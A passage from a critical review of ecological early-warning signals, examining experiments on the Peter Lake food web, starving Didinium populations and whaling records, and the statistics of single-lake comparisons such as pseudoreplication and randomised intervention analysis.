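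Recovery length was therefore the most consistent indicator, but its straight-line rise in seagrass is not strong evidence of critical slowing down. Near a fold, the recovery rate r falls as the square root of the remaining distance, so the formula ℓ = √(D/r) implies that halving that distance would lengthen ℓ by only about 19%, with a much steeper rise just before the fold. A steady increase fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that turf spreads further into thinner vegetation. To tell the two apart, researchers could thin vegetation in a place where turf can spread but cannot take over permanently. If turf spread just as far there, its spread would indicate canopy damage rather than an approaching tipping point.

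Measuring recovery directly still seems better than relying on indirect statistical indicators. In another of Rindi's experiments, thin films of microbes on rocks took longer to recover from small disturbances as the researchers exposed them to higher temperatures, but the indirect indicators did not show this slowdown. The tidal-marsh study also supported measuring recovery directly.

### Prey fish around the edge of Peter Lake

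The first test of spatial indicators on a deliberately altered whole lake took place at Peter Lake in Michigan. Between 2008 and 2010, ecologists gradually added largemouth bass, which shifted the lake's fish community from small prey fish to these predators. They also monitored neighbouring Paul Lake, where they added no bass, to show the effects of weather and season.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011, *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*) set 30 traps around Peter Lake's shoreline and counted the small fish in each trap daily in summer. They analysed the counts with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different widths. For example, a strong wave that repeats every ten traps means there are three clusters of fish around the lake. If the fish gather in a few large groups, wide, low-frequency waves account for more of the variance in the counts.

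Fish occasionally formed patches in 2008 and 2009, and the patches became more frequent and lasted longer in 2010. Cline, Seekell and colleagues (2014), in *Early warnings of regime shifts*, found rising spatial variance and a shift towards low frequencies up to a year before the lake's food web changed over. An earlier conference abstract, *Spatial early warning signals discerned from prey fish behavior* (Cline, Seekell and colleagues, 2012), reports warning signals more than a year ahead and identifies the low-frequency shift as the strongest.

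However, fish also gather when predators frighten them, and this can produce a very large signal. Suppose 30 traps catch 90 fish. If the fish are scattered at random, the average is three per trap and the variance is about three. If the same fish form three shoals of 30, each caught in a single trap, the variance rises to 81 without any slowing of recovery.

Cline and colleagues expected prey fish to amplify the signals by gathering near the shore to avoid bass, and they attribute the warnings to changes in both the number of fish and their behaviour. Prey fish also declined by more than 80% over the transition. The warning could be useful to a fishery manager, since frightened fish may gather near the shore long before their numbers collapse. But it resembles the early signal in starved water fleas, which hunger could explain without critical slowing down. Bass might have produced the same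 patches by frightening the prey, even if there were too few of them to transform the lake.

Cline and colleagues report no spatial response in Paul Lake, but that result can't settle the question because the lake had too few prey fish to form large shoals in any weather. Its traps were so often empty that Carpenter and colleagues could not calculate the Fourier measure for it. A better comparison would have been a lake with as many small fish as Peter Lake and no added bass.

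It's also unclear whether spatial signals gave an earlier warning than signals over time. In Peter Lake, chlorophyll, the green pigment that indicates how much algae is in the water, varied strongly over time for most of 2009 and early 2010. Patchiness among the fish was most persistent in 2010. The spatial signal seems to have come later, but because the researchers measured fish in space and algae over time, the delay could come from the organisms measured as easily as from the type of statistic.

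### Maps of an approaching algal bloom

In a later experiment, described in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (2017), Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues added nutrients to Peter Lake until cyanobacteria bloomed. They looked for warning signals in the cyanobacteria themselves, which they mapped with moving sensors. Before the bloom, variance, the correlation between neighbouring places and a new index based on extreme values all changed as theory predicts. They could not detect such changes in Paul Lake, which received no nutrients.

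The extreme-value index measures how often the map contains patches with far more cyanobacteria than the rest of the lake. The Long Term Ecological Research (LTER) network reports that this index, the standard deviation and the skewness all increased as the bloom approached.

Some of these indicators are more convincing than others. If nutrients double the amount of cyanobacteria everywhere, the standard deviation doubles even though the spatial pattern is the same. Skewness, neighbour correlation and the shape of the extremes don't change. Changes in these are therefore better evidence that the spatial pattern changed, although they don't show why.

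Wind is another possible cause, because it can push floating cyanobacteria into dense patches. Paul Lake had the same weather but may have had too few cyanobacteria for the effect to show. A detailed map does not remove this problem. The title of an earlier poster, *Simplifying a lake to 10,000 data points* (Butitta, Loken and Stanley, 2015), gives an idea of the amount of data, but thousands of readings from one wind-blown patch are not independent observations.

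Buelo noted that earlier field tests had used either time series or spatial data, but not both. Buelo's team therefore fertilised a lake while recording from fixed rafts and collecting detailed spatial data, and also monitored an unfertilised lake next to it. Standard deviation over time gave advance warning of the bloom in most of the variables measured, but spatial standard deviation and neighbour correlation gave little or none. Autocorrelation over time did no better than the spatial measures.

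Mixing may explain why the maps failed. Wind and currents connect the parts of a small lake much more strongly than migration connects patches of forest, and in simulations by Clarke and colleagues, strong connections removed the spatial signal but not the temporal one. Mixing doesn't explain why Butitta's maps gave a warning, though. With only one bloom in each experiment, we can't tell whether the lakes mixed differently or the earlier success was partly luck.

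## Adding body size to counts in collapsing protist populations

The warning signals so far have come mainly from counts of organisms over time or across space. Hardship also changes the organisms themselves. A hungry animal usually loses weight before it dies, and in many species smaller individuals reproduce less. *Decreasing body size is associated with reduced calving probability* describes this link in North Atlantic right whales, which breed on stored energy and can store less if they are small. A population may therefore keep its numbers for a while after its members start to shrink. The spread of sizes can also widen if strong competitors still find enough food and weak ones don't.

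Clements and Ozgul tested whether adding body size to counts gives a better warning of collapse. They used *Didinium nasutum*, a single-celled predator, and fed it *Paramecium caudatum*, the species that Cerini and colleagues later poisoned with copper.

### Starving a microscopic predator

Each *Didinium* population lived in a tube with 10 millilitres of medium and received about 300 *Paramecium* a day, which it could eat within 24 hours. On day 18, the researchers began cutting the supply linearly to zero, over 10 days in the fast treatment, 15 in the medium and 20 in the slow. A fourth group kept its full ration until the experiment ended on day 45. The researchers set up 15 tubes per treatment, but several populations never established, leaving nine fast, nine medium, eight slow and 11 constant. All 26 starved populations died out. Clements and Ozgul think the threshold was probably transcritical,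 though some populations may have crossed a fold if the predator needs a minimum density of prey to persist.

Every day the researchers removed one millilitre, a tenth of the tube, and counted the *Didinium* in it under a microscope. They then measured each cell's width with an imaging flow cytometer, which photographs cells as they flow past. They chose width because *Didinium* is roughly cylindrical, so its width looks the same whichever way the cell is facing.

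Counting a 10% sample gives an imprecise estimate of population size. The populations reached about five predators per millilitre early on, or about 50 per tube. A sample from such a tube would contain five predators on average, with a standard deviation from chance alone of 2.1, or 42% of the average. If only 20 predators were left in the tube, that percentage would rise to 67%. Average width is much easier to estimate. If individual widths vary by 10%, the average of five cells has a standard error of only about 4.5%. A single sample would therefore reveal a 15% fall in width but not a 15% fall in numbers.

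### Building the combined index

The researchers calculated seven indicators for each population. Five came from the counts: the coefficient of variation, the lag-1 autocorrelation, a closely related autoregressive coefficient, the return rate, and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations. The other two were the mean and standard deviation of width. They tried all 127 possible sets of one to seven indicators.

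They added up the indicators' standardised scores, as Drake and Griffen had done for water fleas, and set the alarm threshold at one or two standard deviations above the running mean. They reversed the signs of mean width and return rate because both should fall before a collapse.

Suppose an ecologist has ten days of data and combines two indicators. On the first nine days, each indicator's score averaged zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the sum of the two had a standard deviation of 1.4. The measurements on day 10 are as follows:

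| Indicator | Average so far | Standard deviation | Day 10 | Score | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Mean width, micrometres | 80 | 2 | 75 | 2.5, sign reversed | 2.7 |
| Sum | | | | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Neither indicator reaches its alarm level, set at two standard deviations, but their sum reaches its own. The levels are above 2 because the running mean and standard deviation include day 10, so an unusual value on that day raises the level it has to reach.

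An index that rises by the same amount every day never gets more than 1.73 standard deviations above its running mean, however long the rise lasts. The stricter alarm under this rule can therefore miss a steady deterioration, though it responds to a sudden change after a quiet period.

### How often the alarms were right

With the alarm set at two standard deviations, the best indices gave correct warnings in up to 65% of the collapsing populations, as early as 11 days before the threshold, and false alarms in about 10% of the constant populations. With the alarm set at one standard deviation, warnings came up to 16 days ahead, but more than half of the constant populations also set off an alarm.

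Clements and Ozgul compared indices mainly by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the true-alarm rate. The best index overall by this measure combined the coefficient of variation of the counts with the mean and standard deviation of width. With the stricter alarm, adding width reduced false alarms and caught more collapses. With the looser one, adding width left the false-alarm rate about the same and made both true and false alarms come earlier. Counts alone sometimes did better. In the medium treatment, for example, return rate was the most reliable indicator at one standard deviation.

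They also report that 85% of the most reliable indices included width at the stricter threshold, and about 60% at the looser one. These figures don't strongly support measuring size, because 96 of the 127 possible indices, or 76%, include at least one measure of width. In a top 20, the reported shares correspond to 17 and 12 indices, compared with about 15 if the 20 were picked at random. Width was therefore only slightly overrepresented at the stricter threshold and was underrepresented at the looser one.

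The best-performing index is better evidence, but the researchers picked it from 127 candidates using the same populations they used to measure its reliability, so some of its lead over the others is probably luck. They call the result preliminary and note that their populations may not represent other collapsing populations.

The effect of speed is also uncertain. The best score was about 0.7 for the five slow populations and 0.6 for the seven fast ones. Correct alarms in four of the slow populations and five of the fast ones, with one false alarm among ten constant populations, would produce those scores. One more correct alarm in the fast group would put it ahead. Clements and Ozgul found the opposite pattern in their harvest simulations when they gave every population a record of the same length, as they did in this experiment.

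### Which populations they analysed

The 65% figure leaves out ten of the 26 populations that died. Clements and Ozgul dated each threshold as Drake and Griffen had, by finding when the smoothed growth ratio fell below 1 and stayed there. Only seven fast, four medium and five slow populations met this criterion, so Clements and Ozgul dropped the rest. They think the others probably failed it because counting a 10% sample added noise.

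If the best index caught about ten of the 16 remaining populations, its success rate across all 26 could be anywhere from 38% to 77%, depending on how many of the ten excluded populations would have set off an alarm. The lower part of that range seems more likely, because populations with counts too noisy to date a threshold probably also had noisier indicators. The researchers knew when every population went extinct, so they could have counted back from that date instead and kept all 26.

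They also removed one of the 11 constant populations because it appeared to cross the threshold. There is a case for this, since an alarm before a real decline isn't clearly false. But the population's food supply never changed, and an unstable control is the kind that might trigger a false alarm. If it had triggered one, the false-alarm rate would have risen from about one in ten to two in 11, or 18%. Even without this problem, one false alarm in ten populations is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%.

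The researchers analysed only the last 20 daily readings before each threshold, and 20 readings from each constant population. Equal lengths make the comparison fairer, because a longer record has more chances to set off an alarm. However, researchers can identify those last 20 days only after a population has crossed its threshold. The cut also gave the populations different baselines. A fast population that crossed on day 32 would have had six days of full feeding in its record, while a slow one that crossed on day 38, when its food ran out, would have had none. The alarm rule is poor at detecting a change that is already under way when the record begins.

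Clements and Ozgul expect body size to fall because the animals are short of food, so it measures hunger rather than critical slowing down. As in the water flea experiment, the researchers didn't include a hungry but stable group, so the 10% false-alarm rate is little guide to how often the index would wrongly signal a collapse in such a population.

### Shorter and sparser records

Most wild populations have much worse records than these. In *Effect of time series length and resolution*, Arkilanian, Clements and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the starved *Didinium* populations using readings from every second day. Separately, they shortened the daily records by removing the earliest readings one at a time until six were left. They measured the trend in each indicator with Kendall's tau and counted a collapse as missed if tau was zero or negative.

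The standard deviation and autocorrelation of the counts mostly failed even with the longest records. Adding mean width produced a positive average trend at almost every record length and sampling interval. The exception was autocorrelation combined with width in the slow treatment when the record covered less than five generations. Width alone also worked well, so the counts may have contributed little.

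In simulations that used counts alone, Arkilanian and colleagues found that a fast decline required at least ten generations of data and a moderate one about five. For Atlantic bluefin tuna, ten generations take 22 to 35 years. The median record in the Living Planet Index, a large database of animal populations, covers six years. The length of a generation is uncertain even for *Didinium*. A ten-day warning spans about five generations if each lasts about two days, as Arkilanian and colleagues estimated, but Clements and Ozgul treated ten days as about 20 generations.

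The reanalysis left out the constant populations, so it measured missed collapses but not false alarms. In a record with no real trend, tau is positive about half the time, so a manager who acted on any positive value would raise the alarm for about half of all healthy populations. Width fell consistently as food ran out, even in short records, but it is still unknown how often width drifts downwards in healthy populations.

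### When numbers fall first

Baruah, Clements and colleagues (2018), in *When do shifts in trait dynamics precede population declines?*, explain why size should give less warning of rapid change. In their model, the environment favours an ideal body size, and individuals far from it leave fewer offspring. Suppose the ideal moves a distance δ away from the population's average in one generation. The average then shifts by an amount proportional to δ, while the share of the population lost is

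1 − exp(−δ²/2S),

where S is larger when the population tolerates a mismatch better. For small changes, the loss is proportional to δ². A change one tenth as large therefore moves body size one tenth as far but costs only about a hundredth as many individuals. Under gradual change, size moves noticeably while numbers barely fall. A large, sudden change kills many individuals before the average can adjust.

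The *Didinium* data partly match the model. When food fell fast, numbers declined before width in seven of nine populations. Width changed first in seven of nine populations in the medium treatment, but in only four of seven in the slow treatment, where the model predicts that width should work best as a warning. Baruah and colleagues suggest that very slow starvation produced only small changes in width. They judged which changed first by comparing the accumulated percentage changes in width and numbers, so numbers can be scored as changing first even if they crashed after a small change in width.

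Tests on other species have also given mixed results. When Clements, Baruah and Ozgul warmed *Askenasia volvox*, signals that included body size were more reliable than those from counts alone across the warming treatments and habitats they tested. In *Early warning indicators of population collapse in a seasonal environment*, Burant, Park and colleagues (2021) removed 10% or 20% of fruit flies' habitat each generation, in either the breeding or the non-breeding season, and measured body mass and activity as well as numbers. Including mass and activity generally improved the warnings when habitat was lost in the breeding season. The indicators predicted collapse less well when it was lost in the non-breeding season, probably because of differences in how well the flies could make up their losses in the following season.

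The copper experiment suggests that behaviour may be more useful than size. Cerini and colleagues found that the swimming speed of poisoned *Paramecium* diverged from that of the controls about 48 hours before collapse, and body length about 30 hours before. The coefficient of variation of the counts followed at 26 hours. Length gave only four hours' more warning than the counts, well within the uncertainty of its timing, while speed gave almost a full generation more. When flatworms attacked, neither speed nor length showed a clear trend. The researchers suspect that the survivors changed little because the predators killed quickly and the dishes were too small for the prey to escape.

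Clements, Blanchard and colleagues (2017) used commercial whaling records to test body size as a warning signal in the wild. In *Body size shifts and early warning signals precede the historic collapse*, they reported that the average length of caught whales fell by up to four metres over 70 years, and that warnings were detectable up to 40 years before whale stocks collapsed worldwide. But catch records also depend on where whalers hunt and what they write down. In *Whaling catch data are not reliable for analyzing body size shifts*, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2018) point out that Soviet and Japanese whalers falsified the lengths of many sperm whales. Soviet whalers did so to hide catches below the legal minimum of 11.6 metres. In the southern hemisphere, whalers also moved from icy waters, where they caught mostly large male sperm whales, towards areas with more females and young, which are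 smaller.

Blue whales are a more direct problem for the idea that size changes first. Clapham and Ivashchenko agree that overhunting probably makes whales smaller on average, but the reported fall in the length of Antarctic blue whales came only after hunting had reduced the population to 1% of its former size. Some of the apparent shrinkage may also have occurred because whalers began catching pygmy blue whales, a smaller subspecies, in the early 1960s.

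## Adding predators to Peter Lake, 2008 to 2010

The prey fish that gathered around the shore of Peter Lake were part of a larger experiment on its food web. *Passing the point of no return* (Seekell, 2016) calls the experiment the first whole-ecosystem proof that warning signals can appear before a tipping point. Carpenter and colleagues added bass at the top of the food chain and looked for warnings in the algae, three steps below.

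### One basin, two food webs

Peter and Paul Lakes, in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, were once a single basin. An earthen dike now divides them, with Paul slightly upstream. Peter covers 2.6 hectares and has a maximum depth of 19.6 metres, and Paul is about two thirds as large. In 1951, researchers added lime to Peter but not to Paul. Peter's water became clearer and less acidic, and stayed that way until at least 1984. *Paul and Peter lakes*, a follow-up study of the liming, describes Peter's plankton as the more variable of the two.

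The lakes also had different fish. Largemouth bass had dominated Paul for at least 30 years. They had dominated Peter too until about 1991, when researchers removed many of them in earlier experiments and small fish such as minnows took over, according to Seekell, Cline and colleagues (2013) in *Evidence of alternate attractors from a whole-ecosystem regime shift experiment*.

Adult bass eat small fish, small fish eat zooplankton (tiny drifting animals), and zooplankton eat algae. Adding bass should therefore reduce the number of small fish, which lets larger zooplankton thrive and eat more algae. Ecologists call this a trophic cascade.

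A cascade can occur without a tipping point, but there is reason to expect a tipping point in Peter Lake because small fish compete with young bass and eat some of them. While small fish are plentiful, few young bass reach adulthood, so adult bass stay rare. If there are enough adult bass to thin out the small fish, more young bass survive and thin them out further. A food web dominated by either small fish or bass can therefore maintain itself.

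### How the lake changed

In May 2008, the researchers first slightly strengthened Peter Lake's existing food web by adding 1,200 golden shiners, a kind of minnow, which increased the stock of small fish by less than 10%. They wanted the lake to change slowly enough for the statistics to detect the change.

Peter had about 39 adult bass before the additions. The team added 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and another 15 that July. If none died, this roughly doubled the adult population, to about 81. Paul, the smaller lake, had between 200 and 330.

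The bass in Peter Lake then bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,281 young bass (95% confidence interval 1,088 to 1,560). Many survived the winter, and by the middle of 2010 they were large enough to eat small minnows. By about 18 August 2010 (day 230), Peter resembled Paul in its numbers of small fish, its zooplankton biomass and its algae. The researchers added no bass in 2010 but added 32 more in June 2011, in case a harsh winter killed enough bass to reverse the change.

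Unlike the yeast researchers, the team did not measure the threshold. Seekell and colleagues say their analysis could not give a value for it. The stocking records suggest only that it lay between 39 adult bass, which had not displaced the small fish, and about 81, which did.

### Warning signals in the algae

From mid-May to early September each year, the team measured chlorophyll in a daily water sample from each lake. Floating sensors also recorded it every five minutes. For each day, the team calculated the variance and skewness of the previous 28 daily samples. They estimated the recovery rate, 1 − λ, by fitting a straight line that predicts each day's chlorophyll from the previous day's.

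To compare slow and fast fluctuations in the sensor data, the researchers divided the average power of fluctuations lasting more than a day by the average power of those lasting between 15 minutes and three hours.

| Indicator | When Peter Lake showed the expected signal |
|---|---|
| Variance | Most of summer 2009 and early summer 2010 |
| Recovery rate | Near zero from 4 to 29 July 2009, and until 25 July 2010 |
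| Skewness | High values in 2009, swings from low to high in 2010 |
| Low-frequency power | Late summer 2008, much of 2009 and the first half of 2010 |

In each of the three years before the experiment, the coefficient of variation of weekly chlorophyll was lower in Peter than in Paul, so Peter's algae had not been unusually variable beforehand. The timing of the signals also matched the prediction of an earlier model of the lake, in which they appeared after the first bass arrived and lasted until the new food web settled.

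However, critical slowing down is only one possible cause. Carpenter and colleagues also expected heavier grazing to set off cycles. In these cycles, zooplankton eat most of the algae, run short of food and decline, and then the algae grow back. Chlorophyll did swing strongly in 2009 and the first half of 2010. Cycles raise the variance, and slow cycles also look like a loss of stability. In a smooth cycle that repeats every 40 days, the correlation between one day and the next is 0.99. The method would give a recovery rate of about 0.01, even if the lake returned quickly to its normal cycle after every disturbance.

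Recovery can also slow when a steady population is about to start cycling, but this slowing should come before the cycles begin. Seekell and colleagues found that catches of small fish started to oscillate soon after the first bass addition in July 2008, a year before the algae's recovery rate approached zero.

### Earlier and later signals elsewhere in the lake

Seekell and his co-workers tested for another pattern, clustered variance, which economists call conditional heteroskedasticity. In a stable lake, a large error in predicting one day's value shouldn't make a large error more likely the next day. Near a tipping point, quiet periods should give way to turbulent ones in which large errors follow one another. Within 50-day windows, the researchers predicted each day's value from the previous four, squared the errors and checked whether large squared errors tended to come in succession.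 They counted a p-value below 0.1 as a warning.

The test gave a warning in Peter Lake's chlorophyll data for almost all of summer 2009 and the first half of summer 2010. It gave an earlier warning in the catches of small fish, in the second half of 2008. Seekell considers the test the most powerful indicator the group tried and the best at avoiding false alarms. He suggests that its built-in cut-off reduces the need for comparison with a pristine lake.

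The early signal from the fish has a simpler explanation than an approaching tipping point. Any 50-day window that ended before 25 August 2008 included days before and after the first bass arrived. Catches fell as soon as the bass were in the lake, and small catches vary less than large ones. The variance therefore changed partway through the window, which is what the test detects.

The cut-off also protects only against warnings that arise by chance. In 2011, after Peter Lake had settled into its new state, a sudden cold spell drove sunfish off their nests near the shore, and the catch data briefly produced another warning. To interpret such a warning, a manager would still need to know how the weather had affected the fish.

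Zooplankton gave a much later signal. Pace, Carpenter and colleagues found in *Zooplankton provide early warnings of a regime shift* (2013) that the variance and autocorrelation of total zooplankton biomass were similar in the two lakes in 2008 and 2009, but both statistics rose in Peter in 2010. Sampling began in mid-May and each statistic needed 28 days of data, so the earliest possible warning that year was about nine weeks before 18 August.

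This order is odd because zooplankton sit between the fish and the algae in the food chain, yet the warning appeared in the algae a year earlier. Total zooplankton biomass may have been the wrong thing to measure. Larger species of *Daphnia* were replacing smaller ones, and their average length in Peter rose from about 0.8 to 1 millimetre over the three years, with no change in Paul. Larger animals can graze more effectively without increasing the total weight of zooplankton. Previous experiments in these lakes had also changed the size of the zooplankton but not their biomass.

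### Readings from automatic sensors

Daily sampling takes a lot of work, so *Understanding and anticipating change in aquatic ecosystems* (Batt, 2014) tested whether sensors could provide the same warning. The sensors recorded oxygen, pH and chlorophyll directly. Batt also used the oxygen readings to calculate the lake's metabolism, which is how much its organisms photosynthesise and respire each day, since photosynthesis adds oxygen during daylight and respiration removes it day and night.

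Batt dated the warnings with a rule called quickest detection. Each day, one calculates how probable the indicator's value would be near a threshold and divides this by how probable it would be far from one. If this ratio is Λ, the running score is

R today = (1 + R yesterday) × Λ.

The alarm goes off when R reaches a set level, say 100. If R starts at zero and Λ is 2 every day, R rises to 2, 6, 14, 30, 62 and then 126, so the alarm goes off on the sixth day. If Λ is instead 0.5 every day, R never exceeds 1. The alarm therefore requires either very strong evidence or evidence that accumulates over several days. But Batt's indicators came from overlapping 28-day windows, so a single unusual week can keep raising R for about a month.

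The direct readings mostly gave their first alarms in 2009, as early as the hand-collected chlorophyll samples did. The exceptions were the autocorrelation time of pH, which gave an alarm in 2008, and the standard deviation of oxygen, which gave none until 2010.

The calculated rates did worse. Photosynthesis never gave an alarm. The autocorrelation time of respiration gave one in 2008, and that of net production (photosynthesis minus respiration) gave one in 2009. The standard deviation confirmed neither alarm. Batt suggests that the calculations added enough noise to hide the signal.

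A single pH or chlorophyll sensor gave a clearer signal than metabolism did, at lower cost, even though metabolism combines the activity of the whole lake and might seem more informative.

### An unknown mechanism under ideal conditions

Carpenter and colleagues say they don't know the precise mechanism of the shift. A statistical test found nonlinear behaviour in Peter's algae but not in Paul's, which is compatible with many mechanisms. Seekell and colleagues consider the possibility that bass merely frightened the minnows into hiding, without helping young bass survive. Many young bass lived through the winter of 2009, which is evidence against this, although one good breeding year could have been luck.

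It's also unclear whether adding bass resembled the slow change in conditions that the theory assumes. If the system consists of small fish and plankton, bass are an outside driver, and adding them reshapes the valley gradually in the ball-and-cup picture. If the system includes the bass, adding them pushes the ball towards the next valley, and the lake could shift even if its original valley had not become shallower. Seekell and colleagues intended the first interpretation and treated bass as a slowly changing variable. But after July 2009, the bass population grew by breeding, which depended on the small fish.

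The researchers describe their conditions as ideal for detecting warnings. They sampled both lakes often and in the same way, and they changed the fish community slowly compared with the response of the plankton. But largemouth bass live for about ten years, and the team made all three additions within 54 weeks, so the change was not slow compared with the lives of the fish. If the fish community was recovering more slowly from disturbances, a 28-day window would have been far too short to show it. The algae may have responded to the changes in the fish community without being close to a tipping point themselves.

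### More than a year before what?

The paper on the Peter Lake experiment claims that signals appeared more than a year before the transition was complete. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* described the signal less carefully, as a "death knell" for the lake's ecosystem. Peter Lake didn't collapse in the ordinary sense, since it returned to the kind of food web it had before 1991.

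That claim is correct. The algae's recovery rate approached zero on 4 July 2009, 410 days before 18 August 2010. But the food web was already reorganising when this signal appeared, as Carpenter and colleagues state. Seekell and colleagues say the transition began soon after the first bass were added, which was about a year before the signal.

The point of no return is harder to date. Seekell's essay puts the tipping point in 2010 and reports warnings up to a year and a half before it. But researchers added the last bass before the shift on about 21 July 2009. The lake completed the shift without any more, so it may already have had enough bass to tip by then. If so, the recovery rate gave about 17 days' warning.

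The papers differ even on when the transition was complete. Carpenter and colleagues consider the two food webs similar by August 2010, while Pace and colleagues describe the transition as moving to completion in 2011. If the later date is used, even the zooplankton signal came many months before completion.

The useful lead time depends on what a manager can still do. If she could only stop adding bass, a warning in July 2009 would have left her two and a half weeks before the final addition. The low-frequency signal in late summer 2008 would have given her most of a year, but only 12 bass had been added by then, and nobody knows whether stopping there would have kept the small fish dominant. If she could also remove bass, as earlier experimenters had done to shift Peter Lake the other way, she might have had until well into 2010.

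There was also simpler evidence of the change. Catches of small fish began to fall as soon as the first bass arrived, and by late August 2009 the lake contained more than a thousand young bass. The statistics would have been most useful to someone who measured only the algae and did not know the fish were changing. A chlorophyll sensor could have shown that person that something was wrong more than a year before the new food web settled, but not what was wrong or whether there was still time to stop it. Carpenter and colleagues did not design the experiment to test whether acting on a warning could reverse the shift.

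## What one treated lake and one reference lake can show

A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes records about 30,000 values over a summer. The Peter Lake experiment produced a great deal of data, but from only one lake with added bass and one without. If a disease had killed much of Peter Lake's zooplankton in 2009, the lake's algae might have fluctuated just as strongly. More readings would have measured those fluctuations more precisely but would not have shown what caused them.

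### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, named this problem pseudoreplication. Researchers commit it when they test for a treatment effect by counting repeated measurements of one lake or plot as if they came from separate ones. Of the 176 field experiments Hurlbert surveyed, 101 used statistical tests, and 48 of those made this error.

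He illustrates it with a field whose two halves have 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then compares samples from each half at the usual 5% significance level. The test gives a significant result 16% of the time with 30 samples from each half, and about 86% of the time with 300. It correctly detects a difference between the halves, but the researcher would be wrong to attribute that difference to the herbicide. If she instead sprayed small, randomly chosen plots across the field, the false-positive rate would stay at 5% however many plots she used.

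Even if two lakes seemed similar before one was treated, a later difference between them may not be due to the treatment. A test with too few samples may miss an existing difference, and similar systems can drift apart on their own. Hurlbert cites an experimenter whose aquaria, set up to represent the same conditions, usually became more different as they developed.

Hurlbert objected to the misuse of statistics, not to whole-lake experiments. He praised Canadian researchers who fertilised entire lakes and produced effects so obvious that they hardly needed statistical tests. But a test of early warnings can't easily use such a strong treatment, because the theory applies only when conditions change slowly. At Peter Lake, the team stocked only enough bass to roughly double the number of adults.

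### Comparing the lakes before and after

Two years later, Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker (1986), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, replied that researchers often want to know whether one power plant changed one population, rather than what power plants do in general. For that, they can sample an affected site and a control site at the same times, before and after the plant opens. They calculate the difference between the sites on each date and test whether the average difference changed.

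Comparing the difference between the lakes before and after treatment removes any permanent difference between them and the effects of weather that influences both equally. It assumes that the average difference would have stayed the same without the treatment, which can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a warm spring doubles the algae in both lakes, from 4 to 8 units in one and from 2 to 4 in the other. The difference between the lakes also doubles, even though both responded in the same proportion, but the difference between their logarithms stays the same. Taking logarithms doesn't help if a disease strikes only one lake, and Stewart-Oaten and colleagues say that their design is unsuitable where local events give the sites different long-term trends.

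### Randomised intervention analysis

In 1989, Stephen Carpenter and three colleagues proposed a version called randomised intervention analysis, which doesn't require the differences to follow a bell curve. Suppose researchers measure algae in two lakes on four dates before a treatment and four dates after it:

| | Before | Before | Before | Before | After | After | After | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
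| Treated lake | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Reference lake | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The average difference rises by 3.5, from 1.5 to 5. If the treatment had no effect and the dates are independent, any four of the eight differences were equally likely to come after the treatment. There are 70 ways to choose four. Only the real arrangement and its exact reverse give a change as large as 3.5 in either direction, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With longer records, a computer tries thousands of random arrangements instead of all of them.

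A low p-value means that the gap between the lakes changed by more than the scatter between dates would explain, but it doesn't identify the cause. Assuming that dates are independent is a particular problem because critical slowing down makes successive measurements more alike. If the differences between the lakes have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, 110 daily values estimate their average only about as precisely as six independent ones. Shuffling daily values of a rolling 28-day variance would be worse still, since each value shares 27 days of data with the next.

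Murtaugh (2001), in *On Rejection Rates of Paired Intervention Analysis*, tested the method on 154 pairs of real ecological records. In 61 pairs, neither site had been disturbed, so he assigned an imaginary treatment that began halfway through the record.

| Method, at the 5% level | Significant results in undisturbed pairs | Significant results in pairs with one disturbed site |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised intervention analysis | 20% | 30% |
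| Corrected for correlation between dates | 15% | 28% |
| Allowing for separate changes at each site | 0% | 14–15% |

The original method gave four times as many false positives as it should have. Correcting for correlation removed only a third of the excess, so much of the problem probably came from sites that didn't change in parallel. The last method allowed for this but found far fewer effects. Nobody knows how many of the disturbances had a real effect, so the right-hand column isn't a detection rate. Still, significant results from the original method were only one and a half times as common in disturbed pairs as in undisturbed ones, so such a result is weak evidence that a disturbance had an effect.

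Murtaugh concluded that graphs, expert judgement and common sense may serve better than p-values when there are only two sites. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues had already objected that conclusions drawn from graphs need at least as many assumptions, which often go unstated. They are right, but a graph at least doesn't give a precise error rate that depends on an assumption nobody can check.

### A known cause and a prediction made in advance

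Carpenter and colleagues argue that the warnings in Peter Lake were not false, because the researchers had caused the shift themselves, several indicators agreed, and Paul Lake showed no sign of an outside shock.

The researchers chose when to add bass, so a natural event is less likely to have coincided with the treatment. But the experiment lasted three summers, which was long enough for one to coincide by chance. If something makes a lake's algae unusually variable in one summer out of five, there is a 36% chance that it would happen in 2009, 2010 or both.

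They also had a prediction, because the model that matched the timing of the signals had appeared in early 2008, before they added the first bass. Hurlbert explains in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, a reply to a critic, why predicting only the direction of a difference is a weak test. Two lakes always differ somewhat, so the prediction has a 50% chance of being right even if the treatment does nothing.

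Agreement among several indicators is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the team calculated most of them from the same chlorophyll samples. The prediction for skewness was only that it would be far from zero, so either a very high or a very low value would have counted as a success.

The timing of the fluctuations was a harder test. The model implied that they would grow and then subside, and in Peter Lake they did subside in the second half of 2010. An unrelated permanent change in the lake would not explain why they subsided, but an unrelated disturbance lasting two summers could.

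The signals appeared in both 2009 and 2010, but the two summers were not separate experiments. The young bass that hatched in 2009 were still in the lake in 2010, and the effects of an unrelated event could also have carried over. Repeating the experiment would mean adding bass to another lake, or removing them from Peter Lake, letting it return to its earlier state, and adding them again.

### The nonlinearity test

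The team also tested whether simple linear processes could have produced the fluctuations. For each summer, they fitted a model that predicts each day's chlorophyll from previous days. They then fitted the prediction errors with a second model that allows for periods of smaller and larger errors. If the two models explain all the patterns in the data, the remaining variation should be random.

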